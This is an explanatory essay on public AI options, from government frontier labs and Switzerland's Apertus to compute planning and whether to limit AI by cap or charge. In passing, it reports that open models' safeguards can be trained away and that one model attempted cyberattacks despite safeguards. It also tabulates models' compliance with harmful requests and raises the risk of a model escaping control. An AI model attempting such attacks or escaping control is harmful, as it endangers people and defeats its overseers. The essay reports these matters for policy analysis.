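A developer that follows the leaders can spend less by copying published methods and avoiding some of their expensive mistakes. In 2024, Sanders and colleagues suggested an agency with this sort of budget, about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and $1.65 billion a year. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a single leading training run would cost four years of that budget, and a leading computing cluster more than twelve.

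The "frontier-level" model Klein suggests would need far more money, and one of Sitaraman and Pascal's arguments depends on the government being ahead of everyone. They think it would be safer if public employees were the first to encounter a superintelligence, because they would work in a classified facility without pressure to release a product. If a company reached superintelligence first, a government laboratory a year behind would not provide that protection.

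They also say the government has decades of experience guarding dangerous materials and secrets. Lockwood replies that AI companies protect their training sites at least as well as classified data centres. Belfield's account of weak security at AI companies casts doubt on this, although Soviet spies got into the government's own Manhattan Project.

A public developer that tried to lead would add a competitor to the race. The model in *Racing to the precipice* puts the chance of disaster at 50% when there are four fully hostile developers, each with a capability between 0 and 2 that nobody knows. If a government laboratory joins and behaves like the others, the chance rises to 60%.

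A public laboratory might be less inclined than a private one to cut safety. In that model, a developer has no reason to cut safety if it doesn't mind a rival winning, and a public laboratory might be content for a careful private company to win. But a government that had promised voters or generals to lead the world would probably mind a great deal if a rival won, so its laboratory could still have a reason to cut safety.

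A follower doesn't add to the race in this way, but it gives up some influence over prices. As private models improve, the gap in value can grow until the public model no longer limits what companies charge for difficult work. For email and simple questions, an older model may still be good enough to compete.

### Could the government hire the staff?

Critics think the government would struggle to hire good engineers even for a modest public model. Lockwood points out that a competitive salary would be higher than the president's. He also expects ambitious people to dislike slow decisions and an employer that can't easily fire poor performers. Sitaraman and Pascal hope to attract "more affordable mission-driven staff", a phrase Lockwood finds absurd.

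Sanders and colleagues reply that federal agencies already run space observatories, nuclear weapons programmes and particle colliders. They admit that the Webb space telescope took decades longer and cost billions more than planned. Those projects also faced little competition from private employers for staff, while AI engineers can easily find other jobs.

If contractors ran the laboratory, as they do for the Department of Energy, it could pay more, and Lockwood himself praises those partnerships. But this would bring back some of the dependence on contractors that Sitaraman and Pascal want to end. The staffing objection is much stronger against a plan to lead the frontier than against a plan only to follow it, which could succeed with fewer top researchers.

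### Would politicians influence the answers?

The economist Jeremy Nighohossian warns in *The government has no business in AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that the people who build a model must decide which sources it should trust. A new president might want it to rely more on the Wall Street Journal and less on the New York Times, or the reverse.

This danger is smaller with a public option than with a nationalised industry, because users can compare the public model's answers with those of private models. But a pupil or benefit claimant might have no choice if their school or government office used only the public model.

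Sanders and colleagues accept that political change is a threat. They say that a technology people use every day can't be uprooted every four to eight years. They want it to be run by institutions that act in good faith, but don't explain how to ensure that those institutions do so.

Publishing the model would provide some protection. If a university kept the old version, researchers could ask both versions the same questions and look for political changes. Officials might also give the government's chatbot hidden instructions without changing the model, so the agency would need to publish those instructions too.

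Privacy is another concern, because people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and politics. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk. They call for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

The Canadian proposal shows why such rules would be difficult to write. It criticises OpenAI because employees wanted to alert the police to a user's conversations about gun violence and managers refused. The user later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In a comment on Schneier on Security, Nick Felker asked whether a nationalised AI would have to secretly watch every resident to prevent such a shooting. A public agency would still have to decide when to report someone, and it would be closer to the police than a private company is.

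In *What if the Post Office had its own A.I. model?*, the journalist Max Read recalls an earlier idea for a public social network. The US Constitution would have restricted the government's power to censor the network's users or search their data. Those protections would be weaker for a government chatbot's answers, because courts give the government wide freedom in its own speech.

### What about waste and crowding out?

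Nighohossian calls a government model a massive waste of resources because the government would have to bid against the companies for scarce chips and engineers. He also expects politicians to fight over where to put data centres and to add conditions, such as union labour or American-made equipment. He predicts the model would be obsolete before it was finished. That would be a serious failure only if the model were meant to lead the companies' models rather than follow them.

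Empire AI, a research computing centre backed by New York State and seven universities, gives some support to his point about location. The state put it in Buffalo partly to spread the economic benefits beyond New York City. But Buffalo also has plenty of hydropower, as Read notes, so a site chosen for political reasons needn't be a bad one.

Lockwood adds that parts of the government sometimes shut down when Congress fails to pass a budget, which could leave a public cluster idle. A $20.6 billion cluster that lasted five years would lose about $11 million of its value each day, so a month of idleness would waste about $340 million. Congress could avoid this by approving several years of funding at once or letting the service keep the fees it earned.

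Supporters say a public option would cost little by government standards and would fund work that companies neglect. Sitaraman and Pascal mention research on poverty, disease and AI safety. They also insist that public AI wouldn't crowd out private investment. Lockwood agrees that there is "zero threat" of this, but only because he expects the government to compete badly.

A public model probably couldn't lower prices much without also reducing private investment. If it forced a company to cut its price from 10 to 7, the company would have less money for research, and its investors might put in less. Whether lower investment would be bad depends partly on whether private development is already too fast.

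A public option may threaten smaller companies most. A public model a year or two behind the frontier would be much more like the cheap models they sell than like OpenAI's best. If the government gave the model away, it could drive out some of the competitors that now keep prices low. Charging users what the model costs to run would reduce this risk but make access less universal.

### Utility-style rules for private AI

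A public model wouldn't help a start-up whose cloud supplier favoured its own AI business. Sitaraman and Pascal therefore combine public provision with three kinds of rules from older industries. They don't propose having a regulator set AI prices, as regulators often do for water or electricity.

Structural separation stops the owner of essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that depend on it. US law once barred railways from owning companies that produced the goods they carried, such as coal. A railway with its own mine could have charged rival mines so much that they closed. A similar rule for AI could separate chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers. Google is all three, so a strict version would break up its AI business.

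Lockwood doubts the comparison. He argues that coal and railways each had many other uses, while an AI data centre is useless without chips, and the chips are useless without models to run. He also thinks companies could move abroad, unlike a local water company. Even if his first point is right, Google still has a conflict of interest as both Anthropic's supplier and its competitor.

A nondiscrimination rule would deal with that conflict without a break-up. Google could keep its models, but would have to offer compute to Anthropic and other customers without favouritism in access or price. Lockwood asks whether competition law already covers this. It covers some abuses, but a case can take years, and a clear duty to serve competitors would give a start-up a faster remedy. Regulators would still need a fair way to ration chips during shortages.

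Finally, Sitaraman and Pascal would restrict foreign ownership, for instance by requiring companies to have mainly American owners and directors. The restrictions would be stricter in parts of the industry with greater security risks. Such a rule might let Gulf investors keep their current minority stakes but stop them from gaining control.

Sitaraman and Pascal expect the rules to encourage innovation by keeping markets open. They also respond to people who cite Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, as proof that monopolies innovate. They point out that AT&T was a regulated monopoly and that its regulated profits helped pay for that research.

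However, equal access to compute could make development less safe, because it could bring developers closer together in capability, and *Racing to the precipice* finds that close races are the most dangerous. A limit on the pace of development could reduce that risk, but the three rules don't include one.

Nondiscrimination could also conflict with a developer's safety precautions, because Sitaraman and Pascal would apply it to models as well as to chips and cloud computing. Under a duty to serve everyone, Anthropic might have had to offer Mythos to more than its selected partners. Lawmakers could let developers refuse customers for safety reasons, but a regulator would need to check each refusal, because a company might use safety as an excuse to turn away a competitor.

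## Have publicly funded models kept up with private ones?

As far as anyone outside government knows, no public body had trained a frontier model by December 2026. Several governments have paid for smaller models, which give the best evidence of what a public option might be like. These models trail private ones by a wide margin, especially in mathematics, coding and difficult science.

The gap was once smaller. In July 2022 a group of about a thousand researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM. They trained it on a French public supercomputer, with computing time worth about €3 million. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3. But GPT-3 was already two years old, and OpenAI released GPT-4 eight months after BLOOM.

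Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, came closer to the leading open-weight models in September 2023 with Falcon 180B, which it trained for about 7 million chip-hours on hardware rented from Amazon. Falcon narrowly beat Meta's best model on a common test of general knowledge, scoring about 70%, but GPT-4 scored 86%.

### Four public models and their rivals

Switzerland's Apertus is the best documented recent publicly funded model. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, and released it on 2 September 2025 (EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, *Apertus*, 2025). The technical report, also titled *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), compares the model with other public and private models on the same tests.

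The table shows some of the results. The English test has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and the multilingual test has similar questions in 15 languages. The Swiss team published the compute figure for Apertus. The other compute figures are rough estimates from a common rule of thumb, which multiplies a model's number of parameters by its number of training tokens (short pieces of text), then by six. For Apertus, the rule gives 6.3, close to the published 6.7.

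| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Release | English test | Multilingual test | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public universities and CSCS | 70 billion | 6.7 | September 2025 | 69.6% | 62.7% | 77.6% |
| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | European universities and companies, with EU funding | 22 billion | 0.5 | 2025 | 65.3% | 56.9% | 75.5% |
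| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Spain | 7 billion | 0.6 | 2024 | 52.4% | 43.1% | 22.7% |
| K2 65B | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI, Abu Dhabi, with private partners | 65 billion | 0.5 | 2024 | 65.7% | 49.8% | 84.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit | 32 billion | 1.2 | March 2025 | 77.9% | 61.3% | 88.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 27 billion | 2.3 | March 2025 | 83.6% | 75.3% | 90.4% |
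| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 70 billion | 6.3 | December 2024 | 87.5% | 77.8% | 94.8% |

Apertus was the strongest of the four public models on both knowledge tests, but it scored 18 points lower in English than a Meta model released nine months earlier. Its score was about the same as Falcon's two years earlier, although the two teams tested their models differently. This fits the Canadian proposal's estimate that Apertus is a year or two behind.

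The table understates the gap to the best models because the Swiss team compared Apertus only with models of up to about 100 billion parameters. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where guessing would score 25%, Apertus scored 31% and Llama 3.3 scored 60%. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released a month before Apertus, scored about 86% on the hardest part of the same set.

### How much of the gap is due to compute?

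Private companies own most of the world's AI compute, and public developers usually share their machines with other scientists. The Swiss team used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) in Alps, one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers.

Apertus's main training run took about 6 million GPU-hours. That would cost about $9 million at $1.50 an hour, the price implied by *Airbus for AI*, a proposal for a shared public developer (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025). The proposal puts the cost of a leading frontier model at $2 billion, more than 200 times as much, though the two figures may not cover the same things. Even if Switzerland had used its entire Alps supercomputer to train one model for a year, it would have had only about ten times the computing it used for Apertus.

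Limited compute can therefore explain why public models haven't reached the frontier, but not why Apertus trails Llama 3.3, which is the same size and needed about the same compute.

The Swiss team almost matched Meta with a small model but gained much less from making it bigger, which helps to narrow down the cause. Before the final stages of training, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus scored 61.6% on the English test, and a Llama model of that size scored 63.4%. At 70 billion parameters, Apertus scored 65.2% and Llama 75.9%.

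### Data, staff and goals

The Swiss team trained Apertus only on openly available data. It left out websites that had blocked AI companies' web crawlers by January 2025, even where older copies were available. It also filtered out toxic text and personal information. These rules may have lowered the model's scores, but the results for the 8-billion-parameter version suggest they did little harm at that size. The missing data might lower a larger model's scores more.

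The Allen Institute also publishes the training data for OLMo 2, which beat Apertus by eight points in English with less than a fifth of the compute. Open data alone evidently doesn't hold a model back that far.

Some of the difference comes from the Swiss developers' focus on building a multilingual model. About 40% of Apertus's training text was in languages other than English, and the text covered 1,811 languages in all. Apertus slightly beat OLMo 2 on the multilingual test, and it beat Meta's Llama 3.3 at translating between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. Meta has little commercial reason to support Romansh, so a public developer may serve such languages better.

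Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told CSCS (2026) that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Calling the project a failure for not matching those models would be unfair, but it gives little support to the hope that a public laboratory would lead the field.

Skilled staff and time matter most for the later stages of training. Most of the models the Swiss team tested had gone through extra reinforcement learning, which tends to improve maths and coding, but Apertus hadn't. SmolLM3, a Hugging Face model with only 3 billion parameters, solved 52% of a set of competition maths problems, while Apertus solved 31%. The Swiss team could have narrowed that gap with more work on the model they already had.

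The project had a core team of 17 and dozens of other contributors, mostly from universities. They also had to adapt a scientific supercomputer to a job it had never done at this scale. Mismatched network software slowed the early runs, and a fault in the operating system crashed parts of the machine until engineers fixed it.

Tan and colleagues blame low pay, bureaucracy and a lack of product skills for the weakness of national laboratories in general. They also mention a lack of political interest. Sam Altman said in 2021 that OpenAI had asked the public sector for money before turning to private investors, and that "there was no interest".

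The Swiss have since released an improved model, Apertus 1.5, which came out in July 2026 and can interpret images and work through a problem before answering. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the larger version trained on another 2 trillion tokens, raising its total by about 13%. Public AI, which runs the model for users around the world, announced it without benchmark results. In late November the project's home page, Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*, still showed 1.5 as the newest version. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027.

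### Does anyone use them?

At least 70 outside organisations are known to have used Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model, so Tan and colleagues' 2025 complaint that publicly funded models were "not actually being used" is too harsh in its case. People also downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times in its first year, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, but downloads may be a worse measure because one person can download a model many times and never use it.

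The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, searches years of cantonal parliament transcripts with a tool built on the model. Developers have made more than 100 adapted versions of Apertus, including one by SEA-LION, Singapore's public AI project. SEA-LION adapts other developers' models to the languages of Southeast Asia, which costs much less than training one from scratch.

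These jobs are useful but small in scale compared with ChatGPT, which had about 80% of the world's chatbot market in July 2025. Some early users called Apertus "unusable". Low use may have causes other than public funding, since Le Chat, from the private French company Mistral, had less than 4% of the market even in France.

Apertus is also missing from a widely read ranking of AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* gives the first version no score because the testers found no public service for running it. Public AI and CSCS now offer version 1.5, although CSCS limits its service to Swiss academics.

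### Are public models safer?

Outsiders can examine Apertus far more thoroughly than any frontier model. The Swiss team published the model's training data, code and intermediate versions as well as the finished weights. A researcher who found a fault could look for the text or the training step that caused it.

The team also took unusual care to limit legal risks. To keep Apertus from memorizing texts, they used a training method that skips some of the words in each passage. To test this, they planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and checked whether the model could reproduce them. It reproduced only 22 of 10,672 passages largely word for word. These came from works like the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appeared elsewhere in the training data in slightly different versions.

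European law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave the Swiss summary 87 for transparency, but gave its general information section only 48 for clarity.

Preventing misuse is harder with an open model, because anyone who downloads it can train its safeguards away. Hernández-Cano and colleagues therefore concentrated on filtering the training data and left protection against jailbreaks to whoever runs the model, which is reasonable for a model this far behind the frontier.

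Before release, the team checked by hand how Apertus handled requests about weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in rare languages. It found room for improvement but nothing it thought justified a delay. It also ran a standard set of harmful requests on Apertus and other developers' models. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Main backing | Harmful requests met |
|---|---|---|
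| EuroLLM 22B (preview) | Public | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | Private | 11% |
| Salamandra 7B | Public | 15% |
| K2 65B | Public | 24% |
| Apertus 70B | Public | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Private | 39% |
| Teuken 7B (Germany) | Public | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Private | 49% |

Both public and private models range from very good to poor at resisting misuse, so ownership is a poor predictor of it. Independent evaluators produced the results for every model except Apertus, whose developers evaluated it themselves.

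Private models now get more outside scrutiny than publicly funded ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, a week after it was announced. The testers found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. No comparable government test of Apertus seems to have appeared, probably because a weaker model is less worrying.

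### Do public developers publish safety policies?

None of the four public developers in the first table is known to have published a safety policy like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The closest Swiss document is a charter of 11 principles for how the model should answer, such as preventing harm and respecting people's autonomy. In a survey, support for the principles averaged 97% among respondents who took a side. The charter doesn't cover when the model's developers should stop training or withhold a release.

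The law doesn't require them to go further. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and requires extra safety work for it. Apertus used about two-thirds of that, and version 1.5 is probably still below the threshold.

State-backed developers can have safety policies. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company partly owned by a sovereign wealth fund, published one in February 2025. The Technology Innovation Institute, which made Falcon, promised at an international summit in 2024 to write one.

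### An Airbus for AI

Tan and colleagues think public developers are too small and too scattered to compete. European aircraft makers had a similar problem competing with Boeing in the late 1960s. France and Germany responded by creating Airbus, which Britain and Spain later joined. The governments provided money and promised orders, and each country built part of the aircraft.

The AI version would bring together countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland. Each would contribute a public laboratory or a private company like Mistral. The joint company would pretrain models and sell access to them under one brand. National members would adapt the models to local languages and run them in their own data centres, much as national airlines fly Airbus planes. Under the plan, the company would start with four laboratories rather than twenty, and its members would agree in advance how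 to close it if it fails.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with aircraft is imperfect. Airbus sold to a few airlines, many of them state-owned, so governments could guarantee demand. AI has hundreds of millions of users who can choose another product. An aircraft design also sells for decades, while an AI model can be out of date within months.

The proposal includes a budget only for a pilot, in which ten people would spend three months building a product from existing open models, with about $150,000 of computing. The pilot would be a cheap way to find out whether the laboratories can work together, but its computing budget would buy only a sixtieth of the computing time used for Apertus.

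The proposal's larger sum is the $18 billion or more that G7 governments committed to public AI infrastructure in 2024 and 2025. That would pay for nine frontier models at $2 billion each, but the G7 includes the United States, which wouldn't be a member, and governments have promised much of the money to separate national projects. Even the full $18 billion would cover only about five months of OpenAI's latest operating losses, and it is less than Abecassis and colleagues expect one leading computing cluster to cost in 2028.

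Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that costs are also multiplying by two to three and a half each year. At that rate, the equivalent of a $2 billion model from 2025 would cost between $8 billion and $24.5 billion by 2027. They support pooling resources across regions, but think most states can't realistically train models at the leaders' pace. Pooled money might close much of the gap between Apertus and models like Llama 3.3. To reach the frontier and stay there, member governments would have to spend about as much as a leading private company every year.

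Success could also make public developers less cautious. Tan and colleagues list "high sensitivity to legal risk" among the reasons national laboratories fall behind, yet this sensitivity helps explain why the Swiss were so careful with other people's data. The joint company would have to compete with ChatGPT and Claude for customers, so it would face some of the same pressure to release early. The proposal suggests independent safety audits, funded by a small charge on revenue, but only for members that choose to operate as public utilities.

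## Can a planner allocate chips and research effort better than a market?

A government could shape AI development without training a model itself, by deciding who gets chips and what they may use them for. It might do this to speed up research, which requires guessing which ideas will work, or to limit how quickly the most capable models improve, which requires judging how much computing is too much.

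### The calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises asked how a state that owned every mine and factory could decide whether to build a railway. The railway would make transport cheaper, but it would use up iron, coal, machines and labour. To compare these, the state would need to express them in one unit. Money prices provide that unit in a market economy, because owners of iron and coal trade with each other. If the state owned all the iron, nobody would trade it, so it would have no real price. The state could still order the railway, but it would have to rely on vague estimates.

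Mises accepted that a state enterprise inside a market economy can calculate, because it buys its materials at market prices. A public laboratory that rents chips in the same market as private companies knows what an hour of computing costs. His argument is therefore a serious problem only for a planner who takes over nearly all AI compute and ends the trade in it.

Mises also accepted that some things people value have no price. Someone calculating the profit from a waterworks couldn't include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil. He thought this did little harm, since people can weigh beauty directly against money. The risk of an AI disaster also has no market price, so somebody has to weigh it directly, and a company has less reason to do so than the people a disaster might harm.

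The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936) that planners could set the prices themselves. State enterprises would treat the prices as given and choose the cheapest way to produce. A central planning board would raise the price of iron if enterprises asked for more than there was, and lower it if iron piled up. Jacek Kochanowicz, who introduced the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, explains that Lange expected this system to beat a real market at long-term investment, because it wouldn't depend on changing opinions about the future. That is relevant to AI, where much of the money depends on investors staying optimistic.

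Friedrich Hayek doubted that the managers of Lange's enterprises would have a reason to be honest, and thought the state would need many inspectors to check their calculations. His best-known argument, made later in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945), is that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ships are half-empty or which machines are idle. This knowledge is hard to put into statistics for a planning board, and it soon goes out of date. Prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and tens of thousands of users economise, though hardly any of them know what caused the shortage.

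In a concession that matters for AI, Hayek allowed that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them.

### Which of ten research directions should get the chips?

Suppose a planner has 10,000 chips and can back five of ten research directions, each of which needs 2,000 chips for twelve weeks. Five of the ten have a 30% chance of success and the others have 10%, but only the researchers working on them know which are which.

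A planner who chose at random would average one success (5 × 20%), while someone who knew the odds would average 1.5 (5 × 30%). The planner could ask the researchers for their odds, but they all want chips, so they might all claim a 30% chance.

A price can separate the promising teams from the rest. At $1.50 per chip-hour, twelve weeks would cost each team about $6 million. If a success would earn $30 million, a 30% chance is worth $9 million and a 10% chance is worth $3 million. Only the promising teams would pay, so they would get the chips without anyone having to collect the researchers' private knowledge.

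But suppose one of the promising directions is a better test for deception in AI models. Success would prevent $100 million of harm to society but earn the team only $10 million. With a 30% chance of success, the team would expect to earn just $3 million, so it wouldn't rent the chips, even though this direction would be worth more to society than any of the others.

The planner could correct this without assigning any chips. A $15 million prize for the test would raise the value of a 30% chance to $7.5 million, enough to cover the rent. A team with only a 10% chance would still stay out. The planner would need to know what the test was worth, but not which team was likely to invent it. A small team might still be unable to risk $6 million, so the government might have to pay part of the cost in advance, which would deter fewer of the teams with poor chances.

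Lange's board could also use a price, raising it until the ten teams asked for exactly 10,000 chips. But the directors of state laboratories would bid with public money. Unless they lost something when a project failed, they could bid as if every project were promising.

Private companies don't usually let their own teams bid for chips. Weitzman noted in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that companies almost never allocate resources internally by setting prices and letting each division maximise its profit. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and gone back to ordinary planning. When Google divides its chips between its researchers and its products, it faces much the same problem as a ministry. The main difference is that if Google neglects a good idea, another company may try it, whereas a national planner's mistake would affect everyone who depended on its chips.

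### Could AI do the planning?

Computers were also expected to fix Soviet planning. In a foreword to Mises's essay, the former Soviet economist Yuri Maltsev recalls a colleague's joke that computers would need 30,000 years to produce a complete and consistent plan for the following year. Planning AI compute would be far simpler than planning a whole economy, because it involves one main resource and a few large users.

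In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection in two ways. It can turn local know-how into data that a company's headquarters can copy, and it can process far more of that data than people can. An early example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which used a computer system in the 1980s to direct when each shop mixed dough, what it baked and when it handed out free samples.

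In their model, a headquarters deals with N local managers but can process information about only K of them. Coordination by headquarters makes a manager's effort λ times as productive. A manager working alone could achieve a share α of what the same effort would produce in partnership with headquarters. If the managers are alike and headquarters can obtain their knowledge, central control is certainly better when

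λ > (N / K) × [1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1)]

With ten research directions and α = 0.2, a headquarters that could follow only two of them would outperform a market if coordination made researchers more than 6.2 times as productive. If AI let it follow all ten, a gain of just over 24% would be enough. Smaller gains may sometimes be enough too, because the formula gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

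Frontier research is a hard case for this argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say that local decisions may remain better during periods of innovation and uncertainty, and that AI still does badly in rare situations with little data. Research teams often face problems that nobody has seen before. Rapid technical change could also create new situations faster than a central planner could learn to handle them.

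The argument also does not favour the state in particular, because companies can use the same tools. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these tools to lead to larger firms and more concentrated industries. In *Would AI-enabled communism work*, a column published in Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that a language model could capture the dispersed knowledge that Hayek described. But he questioned whether markets would keep information dispersed when a few large companies lead the development of AI.

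### Metals in wartime America

The Controlled Materials Plan is an example of planning that worked for a limited purpose. In 1942, before the plan took effect, American arms makers competed for scarce metal, and the government gave urgent orders a priority rating. But officials gave out so many high ratings that a factory could hold one and still find no steel.

The War Production Board replaced this system in 1943. The army, the navy and other agencies told the board how much steel, copper and aluminium their programmes needed. Every three months the board divided the expected supply among the agencies. Each agency passed its share on to its main contractors, who passed parts of it to their own suppliers. An allotment stood for actual tons of metal, so total allotments could no longer far exceed supply.

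Weitzman explains why fixed quantities suit cases where a shortage does much more harm than a surplus. If a factory runs short of a specialised ball bearing, it loses much more than the bearing is worth, because the workers and materials that depend on it stand idle. Extra bearings sit in a warehouse. An AI data centre is similar, since chips are of little use until power, cooling and network equipment arrive.

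America's wartime production had already grown enormously before the plan took full effect in July 1943, so the plan shouldn't get credit for all of it. Private companies still ran most of the factories and made profits. Planners also knew what they wanted, because engineers had already designed the tanks and ships. A similar plan could help a government build data centres quickly, but researchers would still have to decide which experiments to run in them.

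### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry also tried to plan the experiments. In 1982 it launched a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer for AI, and spent roughly $400 million on it. The ministry brought researchers from rival electronics companies into a central institute, where they concentrated on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules, and on machines that would perform many such steps at once.

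The researchers built working machines, but with little commercial success. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy specialised ones. The project also did little work on neural networks, which learn from examples and became the main basis for today's AI.

The Japanese project committed to one approach that failed, but private investors made a similar mistake. American start-ups sold specialised computers for rule-based AI in the 1980s, and that market collapsed before the project ended. Investors could then put their money elsewhere, while the ministry's plan ran for its full term. The project did train many young computer scientists, a benefit that sales figures don't measure.

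Planners today know much more about which methods work. If further progress depended mostly on building larger versions of existing models, allocating chips would be more like allocating steel in 1943. If it depended on a new idea, the Japanese experience would be the closer comparison.

### How China steers its developers

China combines planning with fierce competition among companies. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". Officials can influence a developer through national plans, government purchasing, model registration, access to compute and informal guidance. The national AI Plus programme promotes the use of AI across industry and public services. A 2025 law confirmed that private companies are an important part of the economy.

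This gives companies a direction and some resources but lets them choose most of their methods. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a private hedge fund. The Cairo Review describes the state's position as paradoxical because officials can force developers to cooperate but can't order them to be inventive.

China's data centres show both the power and the weakness of state steering. Local governments and investors rushed to build them after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese media, reported that as much as 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. Some centres were in remote places with cheap electricity, too far from users for services that must respond quickly. Others were suited to training large models, just as many customers began to want computing power to run existing ones. Private speculators caused some of the waste, but local officials can also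 show loyalty to a national plan by pointing to finished buildings long before anyone knows whether customers will come.

State investment has a better record than the empty data centres suggest. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese government funds with private ones. The government funds spread their money more widely across the country and chose companies with weaker records. But those companies then improved more than the ones private funds chose, and private investors often invested in companies after the government funds had.

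This could mean officials found promising companies that private investors missed. But a weak company also has more room to improve, and help from the same local government may have contributed. The study covers investment in many AI companies, most of them far from the frontier, so it doesn't show that officials could pick the next DeepSeek.

### Sharing out public chips

India's government subsidises compute for developers whose applications it approves. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which began in 2024, private data centres supply the chips and the state pays up to 40% of the cost. Developers pay the rest, so they have a reason not to ask for more than they need.

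Officials treat a few projects much more generously. In 2025 they chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, roughly three times what the main training run of Switzerland's Apertus used. Officials who make grants that large are choosing a winner, much as the Japanese ministry did, though for months rather than a decade.

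South Korea tried to preserve competition among the teams it supported. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop national models and offered them chips, data and other help. It planned to compare their work about every six months and drop the weaker teams until two remained. In January 2026 it eliminated two, including the internet company Naver, whose model used a component with weights trained by China's Alibaba. The ministry then opened a place for a newcomer.

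This is close to Arrow's advice to start with a variety of approaches and narrow them down as results arrive. The ministry doesn't have to know the best team at the start, but it has to choose the tests, and teams will work towards whatever those tests reward. Naver's elimination also shows that the contest has more than one aim. A planner interested only in speed would have let Naver use the best available component, but the ministry also wanted a model that didn't depend on foreign work.

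### Should a limit take the form of a cap or a charge?

A planner that wants to slow AI development can do so without choosing among research ideas. It could cap the total compute that developers use for training, or charge them for each unit and let them decide how much to use.

If the planner knew everything, a cap and a charge would give the same result, because for every cap there is a charge that leads developers to use the same amount. The choice matters when the planner is unsure what a limit will cost developers. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency that requires a certain number of rescue flights. Ordering airlines to provide them would be wasteful, since some could do it more cheaply than others. But if the government offered a price per flight, airlines might provide too few.

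His model compares the two methods. Here, q is the amount by which developers cut their training compute, C(q) is what the cut costs them and B(q) is the harm it prevents. The advantage of a charge over a cap is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

C″ measures how quickly the cost of each further cut rises, and B″, which is negative, measures how quickly the benefit falls. The variance σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about the cost of the last unit cut. A charge works better than a cap when Δ is positive, and worse when Δ is negative.

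Suppose the planner wants a cut of 10 units and expects the last one to cost $20 million. The true cost is equally likely to be $4 million higher or lower, so σ² is 16. Suppose also that C″ is 2. A cap delivers a cut of exactly 10. With a charge of $20 million, developers would cut only 8 units if cuts were expensive and 12 if they were cheap. This flexibility saves money but misses the target. The table shows two cases, with amounts in millions of dollars.

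| | Harm grows gradually (B″ = −1) | Harm grows sharply near the target (B″ = −6) |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from flexibility | 4 | 4 |
| Average loss from missing the target | 2 | 12 |
| Δ | +2 | −8 |
| Better method | Charge | Cap |

A charge suits harm that rises steadily with the amount of computing. If a danger appears suddenly beyond a certain point, a cap is more suitable. The strain data centres put on electricity and water supplies is mostly gradual. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a sales tax on data-centre computing to address such costs. This tax would apply to both the training and the use of models, while a tax on the text they produce would miss training.

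The risk that a model escapes control may be the sudden kind. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* says that performance rises with training compute, but with "occasional surprising leaps". A planner who doesn't know where the next leap will come can't be sure that a given cap is low enough. In the basic model, however, uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the choice between the two methods, because it reduces the accuracy of both equally.

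That changes if cost and harm rise and fall together, as they probably do in AI. A model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable is both more profitable and more dangerous. A charge would then work badly, because developers would cut back less when the danger was greater. In the gradual case above, suppose each cut prevents $2 million more harm whenever it costs $4 million more, and $2 million less whenever it costs $4 million less. Δ would fall from +2 to −2, so the cap would become the better choice.

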